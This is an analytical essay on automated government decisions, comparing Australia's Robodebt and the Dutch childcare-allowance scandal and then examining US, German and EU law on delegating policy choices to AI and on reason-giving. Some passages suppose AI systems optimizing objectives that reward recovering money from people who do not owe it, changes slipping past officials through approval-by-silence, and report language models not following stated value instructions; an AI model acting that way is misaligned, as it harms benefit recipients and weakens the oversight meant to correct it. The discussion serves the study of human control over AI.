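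The second settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving loss. Others can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for either payment can ask for an individual assessment instead. So can people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a debt contributed to the death. About 116,000 people had registered. One objector complained that victims again had to produce evidence from a time when they had been least able to keep any. Administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

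Individual officials have faced few consequences from the corruption inquiry. In 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It began investigating them in April 2025 and reported in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four, including Morrison, had not. It did not refer the two for prosecution because some of the key evidence would have been inadmissible in a criminal court. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece, criticizes the decision to hear the witnesses in private.

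### The Dutch rule: one error, full repayment

Dutch parents who work can claim an allowance toward the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based partly on the parents' own estimates, and settles the final amount later. Parents must pay part of the bill themselves. The original aim was to help parents afford to work. Politicians added a second aim, fighting fraud, and pursued it much harder after journalists revealed in 2013 that criminal gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch allowances.

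Two mechanisms caused the harm, and people often confuse them. The first was a repayment rule. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill, the Dutch tax authority treated her as entitled to no allowance for that year. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The allowance covers 80%, and the mother has to pay the other €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,500. A proportional rule would recognize €9,500 of costs and an allowance of €7,600, so she would repay €400. Under the tax authority's rule, she would repay all €8,000.

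This rule came from the tax authority's reading of the legislation, not from an algorithm. The authority believed that the legislation left it no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed for years. Parents who sued on this point tended to lose as a result. In October 2019 the Council reinterpreted the same legislation. It held that the authority could grant benefits for the part of the costs that a parent had paid, and could consider how a repayment would affect her.

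### The Dutch model: nationality as a sign of risk

The second mechanism was the tax authority's *risk-classification model*, software that learned from earlier cases and gave each application a score. Officials reviewed applications with high scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data. In a 2021 study of the model, Amnesty International reported that the reviewing officials received no explanation for high scores.

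The discriminatory model and the repayment rule did different harm. If the tax authority had left nationality out of the model but kept the repayment rule, it would still have ruined families, though a different mix of them. If it had kept the model but made repayment proportional, foreign parents would still have faced more checks, which is a serious wrong, but the mother in the example would have repaid €400 instead of €8,000. The model also doesn't account for every case, since investigators stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents whose childcare agency they suspected.

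In one case, the authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother of three over eight benefit years, and only part of this was justified. It also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare allowances. In 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. She said she had lost two homes because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*.

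### Discovery and repair in the Netherlands

As in Australia, a government lawyer had given a warning. Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. Parents, a lawyer who represented many of them, journalists and a few members of parliament made the affair widely known in 2018.

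In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticized parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker, and his party won the most seats in the election two months later. A second parliamentary inquiry, which covered the state's fraud policies more broadly, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. It found that all three branches of government had failed and warned that similar scandals could happen again.

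An early estimate put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents. The government has since recognized more than 43,000, out of some 69,000 people who applied for redress, according to Rijksoverheid's announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). By February 2026 the state had assessed all of these parents' claims and awarded each at least €30,000, but about 7,400 of them had objections pending, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The average award was more than €40,000. About 19,000 parents had also claimed for further damage, such as the loss of a home or job, and by March 2026 the state had compensated 3,300 of them.

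Palmen is now the government minister in charge of the repair. In September 2026 she told parliament that it might miss its target of the end of 2027. A foundation that handles many of the further claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 to finish on time, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In October the government proposed amending the redress law to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

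Compensation has moved faster partly because it uses standard amounts. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that these don't distinguish a family that suffered for two years from one that suffered for sixteen. Court rulings may add to the state's costs. In November 2026, the Hague court held the state liable to the three children of the mother who had lost €200,000, even though the law on the allowance protects only the parent who applies. The court found that the state had given too little weight to the children's interests when it could foresee the harm to the whole family. It considered the case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

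### Illegal in one country, upheld by the courts in the other

In Australia, the means had no legal authority, and the government could not defend them once a recipient challenged them in the Federal Court. The scheme lasted more than four years because officials kept the legal problem from people who could have acted on it, and because few recipients could afford to fight a debt of a few thousand dollars.

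In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had approved the harsh reading of the law, so the courts upheld the harmful decisions. The Dutch case is harder for anyone who trusts legal limits to keep the choice of means safe, because a system that followed the law perfectly, as the court then understood it, would have demanded the full €8,000.

The two scandals also violated different premises of the division of labor. Robodebt was mainly a failure of fidelity, because the people who chose the means misrepresented them to Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and voters had no way to discover the problem from official statements. Dutch politicians had asked for toughness on fraud and got it, but when they saw what it did to families, many decided that they had not wanted toughness that did such harm. This is closer to the problem with separability, since they discovered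 a limit on their aim only after seeing the means at work.

### What the two cases prove about AI

The two scandals are weaker evidence about AI choosing means than people sometimes claim, because officials chose the methods in both. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, which a clerk could do by hand, and the Dutch repayment rule was an interpretation of a statute. Only the Dutch risk-classification model resembles what people now mean by AI, and it sorted applications for human review. Robodebt reached the second of the four degrees of delegation, in which software decides single cases, and the Dutch model reached only the first, in which software advises. Neither country let AI design the rules or run a program.

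The cases show how automation can spread the harm of a bad rule and make its errors harder to notice. Robodebt's initial plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three years. If officers had needed to examine each file and write to each employer, the department would have had to investigate far fewer people, and many officers would have noticed that the supposed debts kept disappearing. The software let the department make each additional mistake without extra work, but the recipient still had to bear the consequences.

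### What a more capable system would avoid

A capable AI system would probably notice the problem with averaging wages. It could compare a sample of averaged debts with real payslips, find that many were false, and identify the people whose work patterns caused the errors. It could ask employers for the missing dates instead of recipients. Part of this gain would come from better records rather than AI, since anyone with fortnightly pay data can do the calculation correctly.

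The AI could also read the legislation and the tribunal's decisions. After the first few rulings against averaging, it could warn the department that thousands of other debts had the same defect. But Social Services had received legal warnings before the scheme began, and Palmen had warned the Dutch tax authority. A warning from software would help only if it also reached someone the agency's managers could not overrule, such as a court or an independent auditor. Otherwise the same officials could leave it out of the Cabinet paper, and might even have the AI draft that paper.

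Designers can remove nationality from the inputs, but the system might still check foreign parents more often for the same behavior, because an applicant's address or childcare agency can reveal much the same thing. Auditors can test for this. If officials checked foreign parents more often in the past, the records will also contain more of their mistakes, and a system trained on those records may predict that foreign parents make more mistakes. A more capable system would pick up such patterns more easily, so it would need more careful testing than the old model.

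### What it would repeat

Better prediction does not correct a harsh rule, and it can make the consequences worse. Suppose 100,000 Dutch families each receive €8,000 a year, 8,000 of them have a small gap in their payment records, and the rule is to reclaim the full allowance for any gap. Inspectors who check one family in twenty at random would find about 400 of the gaps and reclaim €3.2 million. Software that checks every family would find all 8,000 and reclaim €64 million. Every decision would be accurate under the rule, but twenty times as many families would lose a year's allowance.

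A capable system could also keep the reversed burden of proof. If it estimated fortnightly wages so well that 95% of the debts it alleged were real, 20,000 of 400,000 people sent demands would still receive false ones, and those with the fewest records would find them hardest to answer. Deciding whether 95% is good enough is a value judgment, as is setting any such threshold.

These 20,000 people might be worse off than Robodebt's victims in that the error would be harder to prove. Averaging was so simple that a welfare lawyer could explain the flaw in a minute, and in Amato's case the government had to concede that it had no evidence for its assumption. A learned model's estimate would be some evidence, and a recipient would have to show why it was wrong in her case. Publishing the algorithm, as the Royal Commission recommended, would have exposed Robodebt's flaw immediately, but would do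 much less to expose an error in a model with millions of parameters.

Robodebt's savings target of A$1.7 billion gave officials a reason to prefer a method that raised many debts, whether or not people owed them. An AI system could have the same preference if its objective function counted all money recovered, including money that frightened people paid without checking whether they owed it.

People can also stop staff from correcting a system's mistakes. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organization, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. One of its examples was a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who meet them are not allowed to change the result, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). The government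 has not said when it will publish draft legislation on automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the reasons and let them ask for a review.

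## Which choices may a legislature not hand over?

Robodebt had no legal basis, so no judge had to consider whether Australia's parliament could have authorized it. Some constitutions limit which choices a legislature may hand over, even when it votes to do so. If the US Congress told the benefits agency to "reduce overpayments by whatever methods its AI system finds most effective", a court could still consider whether Congress had left too much of its own work to others. American courts almost never find that it has. German courts are stricter and look more closely at the means.

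### The American test

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress may not pass that power on. But Congress needs help carrying out its laws, so courts have to distinguish that help from lawmaking. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the president adjust tariffs to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. It did so because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

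In 1935 the Court found two parts of a New Deal recovery law unconstitutional. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no guidance on when he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries but hardly defined what counted as fair. Trade groups usually drafted these codes. The Court has not struck down an act of Congress on nondelegation grounds since, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day*.

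Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level needed to protect public health. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that Congress didn't have to specify how much pollution was too much. By the same reasoning, Congress could let an agency decide how probable fraud must be before it investigates a family.

The test survived a direct challenge in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue to find the share of that revenue they must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that these payments were taxes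 and that Congress therefore had to set a numerical limit.

Six of the nine justices disagreed. The statute told the FCC to collect "sufficient" money, which they read as both a minimum and a maximum. This limited the agency because Congress had also specified who should benefit, and had allowed subsidies only for services that were essential, widely used and affordable. The majority pointed out that under the challengers' rule, any law with a number in it would pass the test, even if it gave an agency boundless power in every other respect. Likewise, a law allowing an AI system at most 100,000 investigations a year would leave it free to choose any 100,000 families.

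The instruction about "whatever methods" would probably survive a legal challenge if it covered one benefits program. It states a general policy, and the rest of the program's law would set limits, such as who qualifies and how people can appeal. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the main opinions in the FCC case stress this kind of surrounding law. They also stress proportionality, meaning that the discretion Congress may allow depends on how much power it confers. If Congress gave an AI system the same freedom over all federal spending, the law would be much easier to challenge.

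The standards must also let courts and the public determine whether an agency has followed the law, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*. This is similar to the second part of the fidelity premise but less strict. If the system reduced overpayments by discouraging eligible people from applying, a judge could confirm that overpayments had fallen but might have no standard for objecting to the method. Justice Gorsuch thought the FCC's statute was closer to a blank check, SCOTUSblog reports, and Justices Thomas and Alito joined his dissent, so three justices would already require more from Congress.

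### Large choices need clear words

The *major questions doctrine* has been a more serious obstacle for agencies. As Caputo summarizes it, Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of great significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an EPA plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. Congress had told the EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that these words did not clearly authorize a plan to restructure the country's electricity supply.

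That case was about means. The agency had authority to limit emissions, and its method might well have worked, but the Court wanted Congress either to choose a method with such large consequences itself or to clearly let the agency choose it. This conflicts with the indifference premise.

An AI system could run into the doctrine more often than officials do, because it can search old statutes for powers that nobody has used. Suppose it finds that most overpayments go to people with irregular wages and proposes that every employer in the country report wages daily. Even if the plan were excellent, the agency would probably need a new law. Congress could not easily avoid this by writing "whatever methods" into the statute, since the doctrine exists to stop agencies from finding enormous powers in broad language. Congress could list the methods it has in mind, but then it would be choosing the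 means itself.

No formula determines when a question becomes major, so engineers can't program the doctrine into the system as a precise constraint. The agency could use a rough substitute, such as requiring its lawyers to review any proposed method that would impose duties on people outside the program.

### Vendors and approval by silence

American courts also limit delegation to private parties, which is relevant because agencies often buy AI systems from companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the whole industry, including their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which private parties only proposed rules, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

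In the FCC case, the Supreme Court applied this distinction to a private company that manages the fund and produces the financial projections. It found the arrangement lawful because the company is subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. After the FCC publishes the resulting rate, it has 14 days to make further changes. If it does nothing, the rate counts as approved.

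A vendor's AI system could easily fit this pattern by proposing a new threshold each month that takes effect after 14 days unless an official objects. An official can easily review one rate every quarter, but a system with 2,000 settings could send hundreds of changes a month, and almost all of them would take effect because nobody had looked. An agency that wants real control would have to limit how many changes can take effect this way, or exclude those that change many families' treatment.

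The lower court had ruled that Congress's broad grant to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court rejected this because one doctrine stops agencies from legislating, while the other addresses a different wrong, private bodies governing. The logic is sound, but it allows a series of lawful steps to take a decision far from the voters. Congress tells the agency to reduce overpayments, the agency tells the vendor to maximize recovery, and the vendor's engineer decides to give no weight to a day's delay.

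Vendors can also change policy through updates. An official may approve a model in January and be using a different one in June under the same name. Caputo proposes a legal trigger that would specify when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The agency would then have to follow the procedure for changing a rule.

### Who must be able to overrule the system

In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it. The vote was 6–3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that officials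 who exercise the president's power can answer to him only if he can remove them, and that he in turn answers to the people.

Software holds no office, so nobody needs the power to fire it. But suppose Congress wanted to stop a president from investigating his opponents' districts more often, so it made the system's decisions binding and barred every official from overriding them. That law would put executive power beyond the president's control, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* counts strongly against it. Writing the threshold of 0.8 into the statute would be legally safer, because the president has a duty to carry out the law. *Slaughter* therefore makes it harder for Congress to protect a system that chooses the means, and gives Congress a reason to choose more of them itself.

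Congress could also build its own system to check the agency's. The Supreme Court majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes it as saying that Congress "may not foist" them on the president. A congressional auditor with access to the agency's data could rerun its decisions and publish the errors, but could not change the decisions.

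Supporters of the ruling can repeat Woodrow Wilson's argument that voters need one person to blame. But the president can also remove officials who object to a partisan threshold. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad and might cover many ordinary federal workers, although other precedents protect them.

The majority left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This matters because the bank is probably the closest existing example of this division of labor. Congress has set the bank's aims, which include stable prices and maximum employment, and the bank's experts choose interest rates to pursue them. But Congress has not specified how much unemployment people should accept for lower inflation, so even here the experts decide part of the trade-off.

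### Does a written objective satisfy the doctrine?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning without violating the nondelegation doctrine. Somebody must specify a machine learning system's objective function mathematically before it can run, so the system always has a principle to follow, and a more exact one than phrases that courts have accepted, such as "in the public interest". Coglianese and Lehr also thought that software avoids a worry behind the private delegation cases, since an algorithm, unlike a coal producer, has no business interests.

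The argument works well if Congress writes the objective. A law could require the agency to maximize the money it recovers, minus $50 for each day it delays an honest person's payment. The system would then have less freedom than caseworkers had.

Usually, though, the agency or its vendor writes the objective. In the earlier choice between payroll checks and a simpler form, weights of $10 and $50 for a day of delay led to opposite recommendations, and both objectives were exact. If Congress said only "reduce overpayments", an exact objective doesn't show that Congress chose the weight. Under the doctrine, courts look at what Congress supplied. The Court held in *Whitman* that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by limiting its own power, and a precise objective from a vendor can't cure it either.

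Coglianese and Lehr could reply that Congress's instruction only has to pass the usual lenient test, and that the written objective answers a separate worry, that the machine itself is legislating. This is right for the fraud model, because a person chose every part of the objective and is therefore the policy-maker. But that person may work for the vendor, which does have business interests. If its contract pays it a share of the money recovered, the vendor gains from a low threshold, much as the coal producers gained from writing their competitors' rules.

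The argument fits less well when an agency gives a language model written instructions, because no one at the agency specifies a mathematical objective. The model's training has already shaped how it weighs one harm against another. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) reports an experiment testing whether instructions can replace such built-in values. He and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. In the version where the bystander only pulls a lever, all four models intervened more often than human participants. In the other two versions, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice one person, while the other three models did so readily.

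The researchers then told the models to follow strict moral duties, to maximize the number of lives saved, or to balance the two. Gemini followed the instructions quite closely and Mistral did so somewhat, but Llama's answers hardly changed, and it was hard to get Claude to decide by numbers alone. Trolley problems are very different from benefit debts, and newer models may follow instructions better. Still, the experiment is evidence that different products can make different decisions even when a legislature states its values clearly. An agency would have to test each model before assuming that it follows the law's priorities.

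### Germany: parliament must answer some questions itself

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, came into force in 1949, sixteen years after the Enabling Act let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Article 80 allows parliament to authorize the government to issue regulations, but the statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of that authority. Engel explains that any interference with a person's freedom or property needs an explicit basis in a statute. The officials who apply that statute must also owe their positions to a government that parliament put in office. Like the majority in *Slaughter*, German law requires a chain of people between voters and decisions, but in Germany the chain runs through parliament.

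In the 1970s Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed the *essential-matters principle*, under which parliament itself must settle the most important questions, especially those that affect basic rights. American courts ask whether Congress gave enough guidance, but German courts can also ask whether parliament was allowed to delegate a question at all, however clear its guidance. The more seriously a measure affects people's rights, the more parliament has to decide itself.

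The court applied the principle to university admissions in December 2017. Medicine had far more applicants than places, and universities filled 60% of the places in the main admission quotas by their own procedures. The court ruled that the legislature had to set the selection criteria itself. Universities could work out the details, for example by giving certain school subjects more weight, but they could not invent their own criteria.

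This rule would be awkward for machine learning, which is useful largely because it finds criteria that people haven't thought of. Suppose a university's system found that applicants who had played in an orchestra were more likely to finish medical school. The university would be inventing a criterion if it selected students on that basis, even if the prediction were accurate. AI could still propose criteria, because a legislature could approve them after seeing the evidence. The ruling concerned access to a profession, and the court might allow more freedom where less is at stake, as in deciding which files an official reads first.

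In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link and analyze large collections of data. Hesse's police were using software based on a product of the American company Palantir. The laws hardly restricted which data the police could use or what the software could do with them, so the police might analyze data about people who had given no reason for suspicion. The court found both provisions unconstitutional. It held that legislatures must set the main limits on data and methods themselves, and may leave further details to the administration only if the administration writes them down as general rules and publishes them. It also warned that self-learning systems might move away from what humans had programmed and become hard to check, a concern the French Constitutional Council had raised in 2018.

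The ruling offers a middle way between writing every setting into a statute and letting an agency choose them all. Parliament might let the benefits agency's system compare declared income with employers' reports but bar it from using bank transactions or social media. It might also require specific evidence before the agency freezes a payment. The agency could then set the exact score but would have to publish it.

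The version of Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in 2017 lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for judgment. Under this rule, a system could not decide on its own what installments are "reasonable." But if the legislature replaced "reasonable" with 10% of monthly income, the calculation would require no judgment, and the legislature could permit automation.

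Section 35a puts the value judgment in a public law, where a democrat would want it. It also gives legislatures a reason to write rigid rules, because rigid rules are cheaper to automate. The Dutch tax authority read the childcare law as requiring full repayment for a single gap. That reading left officials no discretion, so a rule like section 35a would not have prevented its automation. Section 35a also doesn't cover advice, because the decision is still formally the caseworker's even if she approves every recommendation in ten seconds.

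German social benefits follow a separate provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation only when nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, though it doesn't exclude discretion in the same words. The authority must also consider relevant facts the person has provided that the automated process would miss. This would help a woman who writes that she lost her job in June, provided the system flags her letter as relevant.

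### The same program in two countries

| Choice in the benefits program | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of reducing overpayments | Congress must state it | Parliament must state it |
| Which personal data the system may combine | The agency has wide freedom within privacy statutes | Parliament must set the main limits |
| When to investigate | Congress may leave the threshold to the agency | The more intrusive the investigation, the more parliament must specify |
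| Sending repayment demands with no human involved | The delegation doctrines don't forbid it | A legal provision must permit it |
| Settings that a vendor chooses | Allowed if the agency keeps the final decision | A private body needs special justification to exercise public power |

The recovery of overpaid benefits shows the difference in practice. Congress has told the US Social Security Administration to recover overpayments, but to spare people who were not at fault if recovery would be unfair or defeat the purpose of the benefits. For retirement and disability benefits, the agency has set the usual rate of recovery itself. In March 2024 it cut the share of each monthly payment it normally withheld from 100% to 10%. A year later it announced a return to 100%, and within weeks it chose 50% instead. Someone with a monthly benefit of $1,500 would have lost $150, $1,500 or $750 a month,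 depending on the date. Congress had not voted on any of these rates. In Germany, by contrast, the statute on basic income support limits how much an agency may deduct from a monthly benefit to recover a debt.

The German approach keeps more value judgments with elected representatives, but it takes parliamentary time and makes mistakes slower to correct. An American agency that learns its rate is pushing families into homelessness can change it in a week, but it can make the rate harsher just as quickly. German law also relies on judges to decide which matters are essential, and reasonable judges may disagree about whether a fraud score is one of them. Neither country's courts would review each weight in a system, so they would miss many smaller value judgments.

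AI may shift some of this work back to legislatures. Engel notes that AI makes very specific rules easier to design, which can move power from administrators who apply general rules to the people who write detailed ones. Parliament could set different repayment rates for a hundred kinds of family instead of leaving caseworkers to judge hardship. But if members vote on a hundred rates that a language model drafted, they have met the formal requirement but may not have made the choice themselves.

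### Tests for what must stay with humans

Legal doctrine mostly concerns which institution may decide, but some scholars ask which decisions a government must keep away from machines altogether. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that governments may automate decisions that follow predetermined rules, while decisions that apply open standards need human discretion. Machine learning may be appropriate for pure prediction, but not where someone must weigh a prediction against other considerations. Under this test, a system could estimate how likely a family is to have misreported income, but it could not decide whether to stop the family's payments.

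Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed a broader test in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). They argue that some functions must remain under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, even if AI would perform them better. Engin, Gordon and colleagues develop the test in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026). The non-delegable core covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. An accountable human must take part in making these decisions, not just supervise the system or check its results afterward.

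Some cases are easy. Routing an application to the right office involves none of the four features, and Engin and colleagues accept that the core does not apply to such work. Stopping a mother's only income because she probably lied involves at least two of them, coercion and judgment, so an official has to decide.

An automatic speeding fine is a harder case. It is coercive, and the list treats coercion as sufficient by itself, so a human would have to decide every fine. That seems excessive when the law fixes the amount and a camera measures the speed. Engin and colleagues suggest a possible solution in their reply to the objection that humans already decide by writing the rules. They say that decisions in the core are precisely those for which rules written in advance are inadequate. By that test, a speeding fine would fall outside the core, but so might the Dutch repayment of €8,000,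 which followed a fixed rule and ruined families.

A human decision-maker wouldn't have solved the Dutch problem, because officials who believed that the law required full repayment would have demanded it whether or not they read the file. The important choice came earlier, when the tax authority settled on that reading of the law. The test works better if it separates coercive decisions by whether people can write an adequate rule for them. If they can, the legislature should write it, and a machine may apply it. Otherwise, an official should decide the case. Even with this division, someone needs the power to stop and report a rule that is producing cruel results.

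Engin and colleagues add a second level to their test, for harm that appears only across many decisions. They apply it to effects on public debate and democracy, such as those of content moderation. It also suits the benefits agency, where one request for a payslip is a small burden, but a system might send most of its requests to immigrant neighborhoods. For this kind of harm, Engin and colleagues require continuous monitoring by an institution that can detect and correct such patterns, rather than a human in every decision.

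Engin and colleagues also answer Coglianese and Lehr's wider case for algorithms. They concede that a good system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. But they argue that these gains don't create anyone who can answer for what the system does. Their argument is persuasive only if the human who answers for a decision actually made it. Suppose the agency's system recommends stopping payments to 3,500 families a year. If an official spends four hours on each file, the agency needs about eight full-time officials. If she spends ten minutes, it needs about a third of one official's time. She can still be blamed for the result, but she has hardly made a decision. Engin and Hand point out that the pressure toward such brief reviews grows as systems improve, because officials find it harder to justify disagreeing with a system that is usually right.

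Caputo draws on administrative law instead. He suggests that people delegate to AI for specific, limited purposes, give it guidance like an intelligible principle, and keep some matters for humans or for AI under substantial human direction. These include the most critical risk thresholds for AI systems and the military use of autonomous AI. One of his easier cases is an AI company deciding which of its systems' possible dangers to test most thoroughly. An AI could allocate the testers, with a human approving any very large shift. The benefits agency could let a system assign investigators to regional offices in the same way.

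He treats thresholds as a hard case. He would let an AI propose one if it has clear enough guidance, but how clear the guidance must be depends on its purpose. "Recover public money while protecting honest claimants" would probably satisfy an American court, but an AI could faithfully follow it with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.8, which meant 3,500 or 500 investigations in the earlier example. Before relying on an instruction, the agency could test it by giving it to several systems. If their thresholds differ that much, whoever picks the system would be setting the policy.

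## Can a duty to give reasons keep AI-chosen means tied to public aims?

Constitutional limits on delegation settle who may choose the means, but they don't show citizens whether those means serve the aim. Showing them this is the second part of the fidelity premise, and Christiano came to think that choosing aims was incomplete without it. Courts mostly rely on the *reason-giving duty* for this, an authority's legal duty to state the grounds of its decision. An agency that reclaims money from a family has to explain why, and a judge can compare the explanation with the law and the evidence. But lawmakers and judges developed this duty for human officials, and if an AI system picked the family, the agency can easily produce a well-written explanation that has little to do with how the system picked it.

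### From the statute to the decision

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to protect passengers automatically, with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. Four years later, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration withdrew the rule. It reasoned that the rule might save few lives because carmakers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected this explanation. Congress had told the agency to reduce deaths and injuries on the road, so the Court held that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

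The Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed only in part, added that an election gives an agency a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again, as long as it stays within the statute. So an agency may change course when voters' priorities change, but it must explain how the facts support its new choice.

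An older case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), governs when an agency may state its reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they bought during the company's reorganization. The commission thought that existing court rulings required this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The government's lawyers also argued that the commission's experience supported the order, but the Court refused to consider this because the commission had not relied on its experience when it decided. Four years later the commission reached the same result for the new reason, and the Court upheld it. The duty therefore makes the authority commit itself to grounds that others can check, but doesn't guarantee a different decision.

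European law has similar rules. The EU's treaties require its legal acts to state their reasons, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to reasons from its institutions. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 1981 that an institution normally has to give its reasons along with the decision and can't supply them for the first time in court. National agencies follow their own countries' laws. Swedish law, for example, requires agencies to clearly justify any decision likely to affect someone in more than a marginal way, unless this is obviously unnecessary.

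Suppose the benefits agency adopts a rule to freeze payments whenever its AI system reports a fraud probability above 0.2. Under *State Farm*, "the system recommended 0.2" would not be an explanation. The agency would have to describe how many frauds it expects to catch and how many honest families' payments it expects to freeze at different thresholds, and why it accepted the balance it chose. Even an exact objective function, which Coglianese and Lehr treat as a guiding principle, doesn't explain why a day's delay counts for $10. But American courts seldom review a decision to investigate someone, so the duty applies mainly when an agency issues a rule or takes money away.

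Courts also check whether reasons are plausible more often than whether they are right, so agencies write their reasons for judges. Caputo describes a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page introduction although the law asks for a "concise general statement". Few citizens could use such a document to check whether the agency had served their aims.

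### Reasons about a person and reasons about similar people

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari apply the duty to give reasons to machine learning. They argue that a public authority's decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the democratic lawmaker's ends, rests on reasons that align with those ends, and makes those reasons accessible to the people it affects. They build on Christiano's idea that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. In their view, a correct result is not enough. If a judge convicted a defendant by tossing a coin, the verdict would be unacceptable even if the defendant was guilty.

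They think statistical decisions can rest on the wrong kind of reason. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car, even if sports car drivers speed more often. A learned model classifies a person by her similarity to people in its training data, so its output is more like the fact about the sports car than the speed measurement. Police profiling has the same defect, but people who profile usually rely on a few visible features such as race, while a model can use any feature, including combinations nobody has thought of.

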